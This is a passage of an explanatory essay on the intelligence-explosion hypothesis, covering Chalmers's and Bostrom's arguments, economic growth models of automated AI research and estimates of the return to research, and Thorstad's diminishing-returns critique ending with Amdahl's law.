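Believers often take comfort in Moravec's result because a power even slightly above one is enough to produce a singularity, but doubters should take equal comfort because a power even slightly below one prevents it. The power has to describe the whole feedback loop, including the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Moravec assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power but had no data on whether it does.

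### From AI to AI++

Speed and numbers are not the same as intelligence. Chalmers returned to Good's original idea and gave it its most careful form, using three levels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average person, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument is:

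1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

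In support of premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He defines intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, a forecast that now looks cautious.

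Premise 2 follows if people first make AI with an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not yield geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't either, although simulated brains on fast hardware might help researchers find another route. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure.

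Today's AI comes from machine learning, and the scaling laws for language models are evidence that this method can be extended to build more capable systems. They also show a requirement that Chalmers leaves out, since much of the extension has come from using more compute, which a clever machine cannot supply just by thinking.

Premise 3 restates Good's argument and adds its missing step, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. According to this thesis, whenever a system's intelligence grows, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. By mathematical induction, the same is true of every later generation.

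Like other claims about acceleration, the thesis depends on the scale used, in this case to measure intelligence. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for one family of machine designs, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The self-reinforcing ability could be programming rather than general intelligence, as long as the abilities that people care about, such as doing science, rise with it. Whether they would is an open question, and he lists their failure to do so among the possible obstacles.

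Some of his other obstacles are structural. Human intelligence might lie near the upper limit, people might be just short of the ability to build something smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% series. He finds the first two implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently stopped at exactly such a point. Diminishing returns worry him more, but he replies that small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance.

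Turing's example is thin support for the proportionality thesis. It shows that a little more ability sometimes produces a far more important invention, but not that it produces an inventor with more ability still, generation after generation. In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

The remaining obstacles are the defeaters. A war or an accident could halt technological progress, or energy and money could run short. People could also decide not to build AI+, governments could forbid it, or AI+ systems might see no advantage in creating their own successors. Chalmers thinks these motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. He notes that a single AI+ that wanted to build better ones would overcome them, but perhaps only if it were the first AI+, because otherwise other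 AI+ systems could hold it back.

### How fast it would go

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of speed. He calls the passage from human-level AI to a machine vastly more capable than all of humanity the *takeoff*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The difference matters to people because a slow takeoff would leave time to build new institutions, while in a fast one everything would depend on earlier preparation. Bostrom analyses the speed with a formula:

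rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, so if it doubles, the same effort produces half as much improvement. The formula is nearly true by definition until someone specifies how to measure its terms, but it shows that a fast takeoff could come from rising effort or falling resistance.

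Bostrom gives several reasons why resistance might be low just when a machine reaches human level:

- **Algorithms.** One missing insight might hold a system back. When a programmer finds it, the system could jump from below human level to far above it.
- **Hidden progress.** A system might use specialized methods while its general reasoning improves unnoticed. Its performance would start to climb only when general reasoning became the better of the two.
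- **Content.** A machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- **Hardware.** Twice the money buys about twice the computers. A program that runs on a personal computer could have thousands of times the hardware for a million dollars.

The last two are less plausible now. Today's language models have already been trained on a large part of the internet, so a human-level successor would have been too. Developers also run the best models on very large and expensive computer systems, which nobody could expand a thousandfold for a million dollars. Bostrom had allowed for this possibility. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, made the general objection early that developers would probably have used any easy source of improvement before reaching human level. It added that each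 of these sources can give only a single boost.

That leaves rising effort. Bostrom expects a promising system to attract money and researchers, and then to reach a *crossover*, after which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. Any gain in its intelligence then adds to that effort, so if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

He also works through a more explosive case. Suppose a constant outside effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. By the formula, recalcitrance must then halve with each doubling. If this pattern continues after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort to the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times as capable 17.9 months after the crossover, and its capability becomes infinite at 18 months.

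Bostrom chose the 18-month figure to resemble the historical pace of improvement in hardware and software together. But the calculation assumes that effort was constant. If effort had doubled along with intelligence, the same pace would imply constant recalcitrance, and his formula would give only exponential growth after the crossover.

The crossover may also be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6* takes Google as an example. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches and the company makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to do a very large share of its makers' work before the feedback becomes noticeable. Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

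### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more or faster computers and better algorithms. These let it think more or better, and it can use that thinking to make further improvements. He calls the resulting gain the *return on cognitive reinvestment* and regards its size as an open research problem.

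He had compared self-improvement to nuclear fission before, but here he added that the length of each round of improvement determines whether anyone has time to react. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

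Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds:

- **Fizzle.** Each gain in ability takes exponentially more thinking than the last. If 1,000 units of thinking yield ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91 units of improvement, reinvesting those raises the yield only to about 6.915.
- **Combustion.** AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, with whom he had debated the matter at length.
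- **Explosion.** An AI improves its own software or acquires more hardware within a short time, and uses each gain to make the next.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion comes from human evolution. If better brains took exponentially more effort to produce, the later steps should have taken natural selection far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use any of these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its abilities should grow much faster than humanity's did.

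The evolutionary record is evidence against the most pessimistic view, at least for brains between those of early hominids and ours. It is weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. A change that is easy for natural selection to produce may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because only creatures whose ancestors kept getting smarter are around to study it.

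He also discusses computer chess, where the evidence is mixed. When computing power grows exponentially, a fixed chess program's rating rises only linearly, as one would expect from the fizzle. But when he wrote, better algorithms had recently improved chess programs much faster than better hardware had.

### The premise that carries the weight

If all of Chalmers's premises are true, superintelligence will exist unless something stops people or machines from building it. His induction is over generations of AI, so it doesn't establish how many years this would take. The argument supports a quick rise only if AI+ also runs on hardware much faster than the brain and no generation has to wait long for factories or experiments.

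If we grant Solomonoff's and Moravec's premises, their equations give a date, but they describe computing power and the supply of research labour, not machines more intelligent than their designers. Ord makes the same point about recent models in which AI grows more efficient, and calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks such a model may set a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. The versions of the argument about superior intelligence have no measured numbers.

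Every version of the argument depends on the premise about returns. Good left it unstated, Chalmers made it explicit, Moravec expressed it as a power above 1, and Bostrom built it into the shape of recalcitrance. It is also the premise with the least support. The evidence consists of the examples of Turing and the hominids and an extrapolation of computing trends, none of which measures how much a gain in AI ability adds to the next one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to justify the growth they assume. Testing the premise requires estimating the returns from records of actual research.

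## Growth models in which automated AI research runs away

Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) introduced what is now a standard equation for the output of research. The equation helps explain why the economy grew at a roughly constant rate through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Recent work on AI uses the same equation but replaces the human researchers with machines.

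### Why a fixed team slows down

The exponents in Jones's equation are elasticities, meaning that each is about the percentage by which output grows when its input grows by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.6, for example, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of people working to improve it. The speed at which the technology improves is

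dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ (delta) is a constant that stands for the productivity of a single researcher.

The power λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. But researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 52%.

The power β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. A good idea tends to improve a technology by some percentage, so if ideas stayed equally easy to find (β = 0), a team of constant size would produce exponential growth. If β is 0.5, the same team's yearly percentage improvement halves by the time the technology is four times as good, because the team has already used the easier ideas.

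Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With L fixed, this rate falls as A rises but never reaches zero, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes four years and the tenth almost 23.

Steady growth requires an ever larger team because L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. A therefore grows by λ/β percent for every 1% growth in L. This ratio, called the return to research, or r, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

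Better technology can also increase the number of researchers. Better farming, for example, feeds more people, some of whom invent things. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the human population grew hyperbolically over the past million years, meaning that its percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. This feedback loop was slow partly because people take decades to raise and train, whereas copying a computer program takes moments.

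### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency and C for the compute that runs these artificial researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. (This assumes that a model becomes cheaper to run as fast as it becomes cheaper to train.) Putting C × A in place of L gives

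dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen by λ. When efficiency doubles, the extra AI labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if r = λ/β > 1, because growth then speeds up with every doubling even though compute stays the same.

In this model, Good's unstated premise is that r exceeds 1. People can check this against data, at least when the gain is more research labour rather than smarter researchers.

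The table shows two cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.933 times if β is 0.5 and 1.11 times if β is 0.75.

| | β = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | β = 0.75, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 5th doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
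| 10th doubling | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| 20th doubling | 3.2 months | 86.5 months |
| First ten together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| First twenty together | 11.2 years | 63.9 years |
| All doublings together | 14.9 years | no end |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 12/(1 − 0.933) months, or about 15 years. The second doubling is less than a month shorter than the first, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data.

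With r = 0.8 the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, but AI labour still cuts the time needed for the tenth doubling to 31 months. A human team of constant size facing the same β of 0.75 would need about 108 years.

Automation would probably shorten the first doubling too, because AI labour could arrive suddenly. If research labour rises tenfold overnight, progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, and every doubling takes about a quarter as long as it otherwise would. The first doubling then takes three months, and the case with r = 1.2 diverges in less than four years. After a hundredfold jump, it diverges in about 11 months.

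A jump has no effect on r, so it can't turn a process that slows down into one that runs away. In the early years, though, it can matter more than r. After a hundredfold jump, the case with r = 0.8 completes its first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, in just under 13 months, while the runaway case without a jump takes 7.5 years.

### Estimates of the return to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Further progress would have to come from software, by which they mean everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If this progress kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because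 it wouldn't require building new hardware.

They expect a large jump in labour at the start. They estimate that the compute used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this could rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to replace researchers may need a lot of compute to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Their rough guess is that efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, would soon double every month or two.

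To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of human research effort, measured by the number of researchers in a field. Efficiency has grown at very different rates in different fields. The training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 16 months in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, every four to six months in machine translation, and every eight months in language models between 2012 and 2023. In one analysis of algorithms from across computer science, almost half of the algorithm families hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

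Drawing heavily on earlier work by Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI, they give estimates of r for five fields.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
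| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but the range for computer vision, which has the best data, extends below 1. None of the fields is language modelling, the kind of AI most likely to do the research. The estimates also measure research effort only by the number of researchers, although those researchers had increasing amounts of compute too. If the added compute produced some of the progress, r for labour alone is lower.

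The figures for computer vision and the other fields mostly measure efficiency, but software improvements also make models more capable. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would. Including such gains, their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. They then lower it to between about 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed after automation, whereas it never stayed fixed in the past.

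They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least fairly likely. Their final range, 0.5 to 2, only weakly supports this, since it extends by a factor of two both above and below 1. The result is still striking because these data don't rule out runaway progress on fixed hardware, which doubters often treat as far-fetched.

Suppose software is doubling every month when full automation arrives, and there is no crowding. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and AI improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days, and they keep getting shorter until progress reaches some limit. Crowding would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

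The form of the equation is an assumption. Part of the evidence for it is that the costs of solar panels and transistors have fallen by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and say that a different relationship could overturn their analysis.

### How fast and how far

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but the size of the explosion also depends on where it starts and where it has to stop. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, research input is L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is compute for experiments, which stays fixed. This makes r equal to λα/β. With their central values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), r is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Under this formula,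 enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, an assumption that other researchers dispute.

They reach 1.2 by starting with the estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Better methods after pretraining add further gains (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
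| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The result depends most on the second row, the bonus from more efficient training. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. Without this bonus, the same calculation would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down. They therefore let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates.

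The next input is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but with their central values it makes software progress only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each of them think 30 times as fast contributes a larger factor, 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't cause crowding.

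Five AI researchers estimated an overall speed-up equivalent to about 10 times for software. When asked about each source of the gain separately, they gave estimates equivalent to about 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

The last main input is the room left for improvement. Training the first AI able to automate research might take 10^28 operations, about 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six factors of ten. They think better data and better learning methods could add another four to ten, for a total of six to sixteen. These estimates involve much guesswork, and Epoch AI's historical data contain no example of an efficiency gain much larger than a hundredfold.

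In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. They put the chance of at least ten years' worth of progress in one year at about 20%, and think that 30 years' worth in that time would require a completely different approach to AI. The results hardly change in a variant of the model where developers use part of the software gains to shorten training runs, so that the generation time keeps falling.

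The one-year forecast seems to depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was responsible for half of recent progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. The range they chose for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it is at least six and a 17% chance that it is at least 20. These would be the chances of three and ten years of progress if the pace stayed constant after the jump. The full model, in which some runs accelerate and others slow down, gives 57% and 18%, so the two effects almost cancel out.

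Whether r exceeds 1 therefore has little effect on these forecasts for the first year but a large effect after that. Their authors say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

### Millions of researchers at once

All of these models use the same λ whether the number of researchers rises from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today would double its productivity within ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, and each round has to wait for the previous one.

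AI research has similar constraints. Some computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single run. Researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model could do this more easily than people, because they can share code and records instantly, but they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

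Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Tools for dividing and coordinating work, such as Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, the earlier results hold. If it rises more slowly than the labour supply but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

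In the last case, progress doesn't run away even if r is well above 1. Nobody knows which case is realistic. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents for a fixed time, to find the team size at which additional agents stop helping and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

### Three feedback loops

Chips would not really stay fixed. AI could raise the supply of AI labour in three ways, and each forms a feedback loop:

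- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each new chip can do more computing.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and machinery, which make more chips.

The production loop has an advantage over the other two. Trammell points out that doubling every input to the production of goods at least doubles the output, because people can always do the same thing twice, such as building a second identical factory. Research doesn't work this way, since discovering the same algorithm again is worthless. Producing more chips therefore doesn't get harder in the way that finding ideas does, as long as materials and energy are available.

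Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough, subjective probabilities that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

The loops more likely to sustain themselves are also slower. People can use a new algorithm as soon as they have tested it or trained a model with it, but a better chip must first be designed and manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An explosion driven mainly by chip production would therefore give people more time to notice and respond.

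### Loops that are too weak on their own

The loops also strengthen one another, because better software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips provide more AI labour for improving software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model many fields of research connected in this way. Their main result is that growth can accelerate without limit even if no single loop is strong enough to cause this alone, provided that the loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

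Software and chip research can sustain acceleration together even when neither could alone. As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research in both fields, the number of chips stays constant, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology. If research effort in both fields rises by 1%, software eventually becomes 0.7% more efficient and chips 0.5% more powerful. The amount of AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it rises by about 1.2%, more than the initial 1%. The two returns add up in this example, so acceleration sustains itself if their sum exceeds 1.

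This makes the threshold easier to reach. Estimates of r for software, such as Eth and Davidson's, concern whether software alone could run away on fixed hardware. If r for software is 0.7, it could not, but a broader and probably slower explosion would still be possible.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises output and some of the extra income funds research that makes AI more capable still. This loop can contribute to runaway growth even where research has poor returns, because it increases the amount of research effort rather than its productivity.

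They then set the model's parameters to match past trends in AI. In this simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In the example above, automating 5% of chip research would reduce its contribution from 0.5 to 0.025, so software would need an r of at least 0.975. This suggests that in the calibrated model too, the software loop contributes most of the acceleration. If so, the six-year figure depends on the same uncertain estimates of r as the earlier forecasts.

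Full automation of software research is also a strong assumption. If AI can't do some of the tasks, people would still have to do them at human speed, which would slow the research as a whole. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

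## The case that diminishing returns stop the process

In the growth models, AI research keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are high enough, and Thorstad doubts that they are. In the version of his paper published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

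He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it starts out improbable and so needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth rarely lasts. In 1960, for instance, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began slowing in the 1960s, and the world had a little over 8 billion people in 2026.

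Thorstad is right that believers carry the burden of proof, and appeals to Turing and the hominids don't meet it. But how improbable the claim is to begin with depends on what is supposed to grow. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, roughly a three-millionfold increase, so long runs of fast growth happen in computing. Eth and Davidson's range for r, published after Thorstad's paper, extends from well below the threshold to well above it. This evidence is too weak to justify confidence in an explosion, but it suggests that the possibility isn't remote.

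### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

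The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by that number. For medicine they use other measures, such as years of life saved per published clinical trial.

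The figures below come from the 2017 working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The last column gives the return to research that their estimates imply, which is 1/β if there is no crowding. They did not estimate β for medicine.

| Field | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.14 |
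| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 0.16 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer (clinical trials), 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.3 |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep growth at the same rate. Cotton and cancer research are partial exceptions. Cotton research became more productive if one also counts work on pesticides and herbicides. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, then much less productive. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006.

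Falling research productivity stops acceleration only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, so these figures alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion, even those for the chips AI runs on. Jones's equation already includes falling research productivity, represented by β, and Thorstad himself acknowledges that some arguments for the singularity hypothesis build it in.

The chip figures show how much this matters. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth of chip density as constant, so an 18-fold rise in effort automatically means an 18-fold fall in productivity. Effort rose that much because demand for better chips was so strong. Bloom and colleagues point out that chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases for which they estimate β. Density grew by 35% a year while productivity fell by about 7%, which makes β 0.2. With that β, researchers would still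 have raised density about a thousandfold by 2014 if their effort had stayed at its 1971 level.

An r of 5 is far above the threshold. If AI did all the research on chips, and the supply of AI labour rose in proportion to chip density, progress would accelerate steeply until something else limited it, such as the years needed to build a factory. The returns for crops are far below 1, but better corn produces more researchers only by feeding more people. Chips and algorithms are unusual because improving them directly increases the supply of artificial researchers.

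The best-documented objection therefore shows that r can be very low and that it differs enormously between fields, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. It also leaves open whether r stays the same as a field matures. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns add up over many cycles of self-improvement. The equation already includes this effect if β is constant, but β may rise as researchers approach the limits of a technology, as Davidson and Houlden assume. The objection still holds in this form, which allows an explosion to start but makes it much less likely to go very far.

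Past figures may also overstate the difficulty for machines. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, a problem called the burden of knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) note that an AI that can absorb far more of what is known might escape this burden. It would still have fewer easy discoveries left to make. Nobody has measured how much of the historical decline in research productivity comes from the burden of knowledge and how much from the shortage of easy discoveries.

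### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's trend

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, rules out diminishing returns. Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports a claim about all levels of intelligence with a single example, the difference between Turing and an average person. The example also comes from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make.

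The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability, but the example would still fail, because Turing's machines couldn't design anything. It is also hard to see why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small, when what Turing designed suggests that it was very large.

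The best defence is that Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one family of machine designs and for a limited number of generations. This narrower claim is harder to refute, but the defence gives no reason to believe it and so does not answer Thorstad's criticism.

Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance one by one. He accepts that developers could improve a machine by giving it more to read or more hardware to run on, or by streamlining a simulated brain, but he sees no reason why such gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Reading the Library of Congress, for example, would give a machine only information that humanity as a whole already has. Bostrom also suggests that one missing insight could suddenly complete a system, or that general reasoning could improve unnoticed. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope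 that an explosion will happen.

In Bostrom's scenario with the fastest growth, he used the history of computing to suggest that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, halves with each doubling of intelligence. Thorstad replies that the effort behind this history rose 18-fold, and that computers with millions of times more transistors did not become millions of times more intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

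The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the effort needed for a given percentage gain. A doubling of chip density in 2014 took 18 times as much effort as a doubling in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors to a chip. The effort per added transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold. If transistors were a good measure of intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen in proportion to 1/I^0.8, where I is intelligence, which is close to Bostrom's 1/I. After the crossover, the formula would still give infinite intelligence at a finite date.

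Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on the second half, the claim that intelligence doesn't keep up with hardware.

### Ability and computing power

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

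Whether returns appear to diminish depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each time. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale for intelligence.

Thorstad also challenges believers to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a candidate, though an imperfect one given Fithian's doubts about its scale.

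The growth models avoid the problem in another way, because they need only more artificial researchers, not smarter ones. So Thorstad's objection is stronger against Good's and Chalmers's arguments, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last, than against these newer models. Economists have a different objection to the growth models.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, one after the other, and each takes a week. AI then learns to do nine of them instantly. The project still takes one week, so the whole process is only ten times as fast. If AI does the nine tasks k times as fast as before, the speed-up of the whole is

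1 / (0.1 + 0.9/k)

Doubling the speed of the nine tasks makes the project 1.8 times as fast, a tenfold gain makes it 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold gain makes it 9.2 times as fast. Further speedups of those tasks add little. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck could hold back self-improvement.

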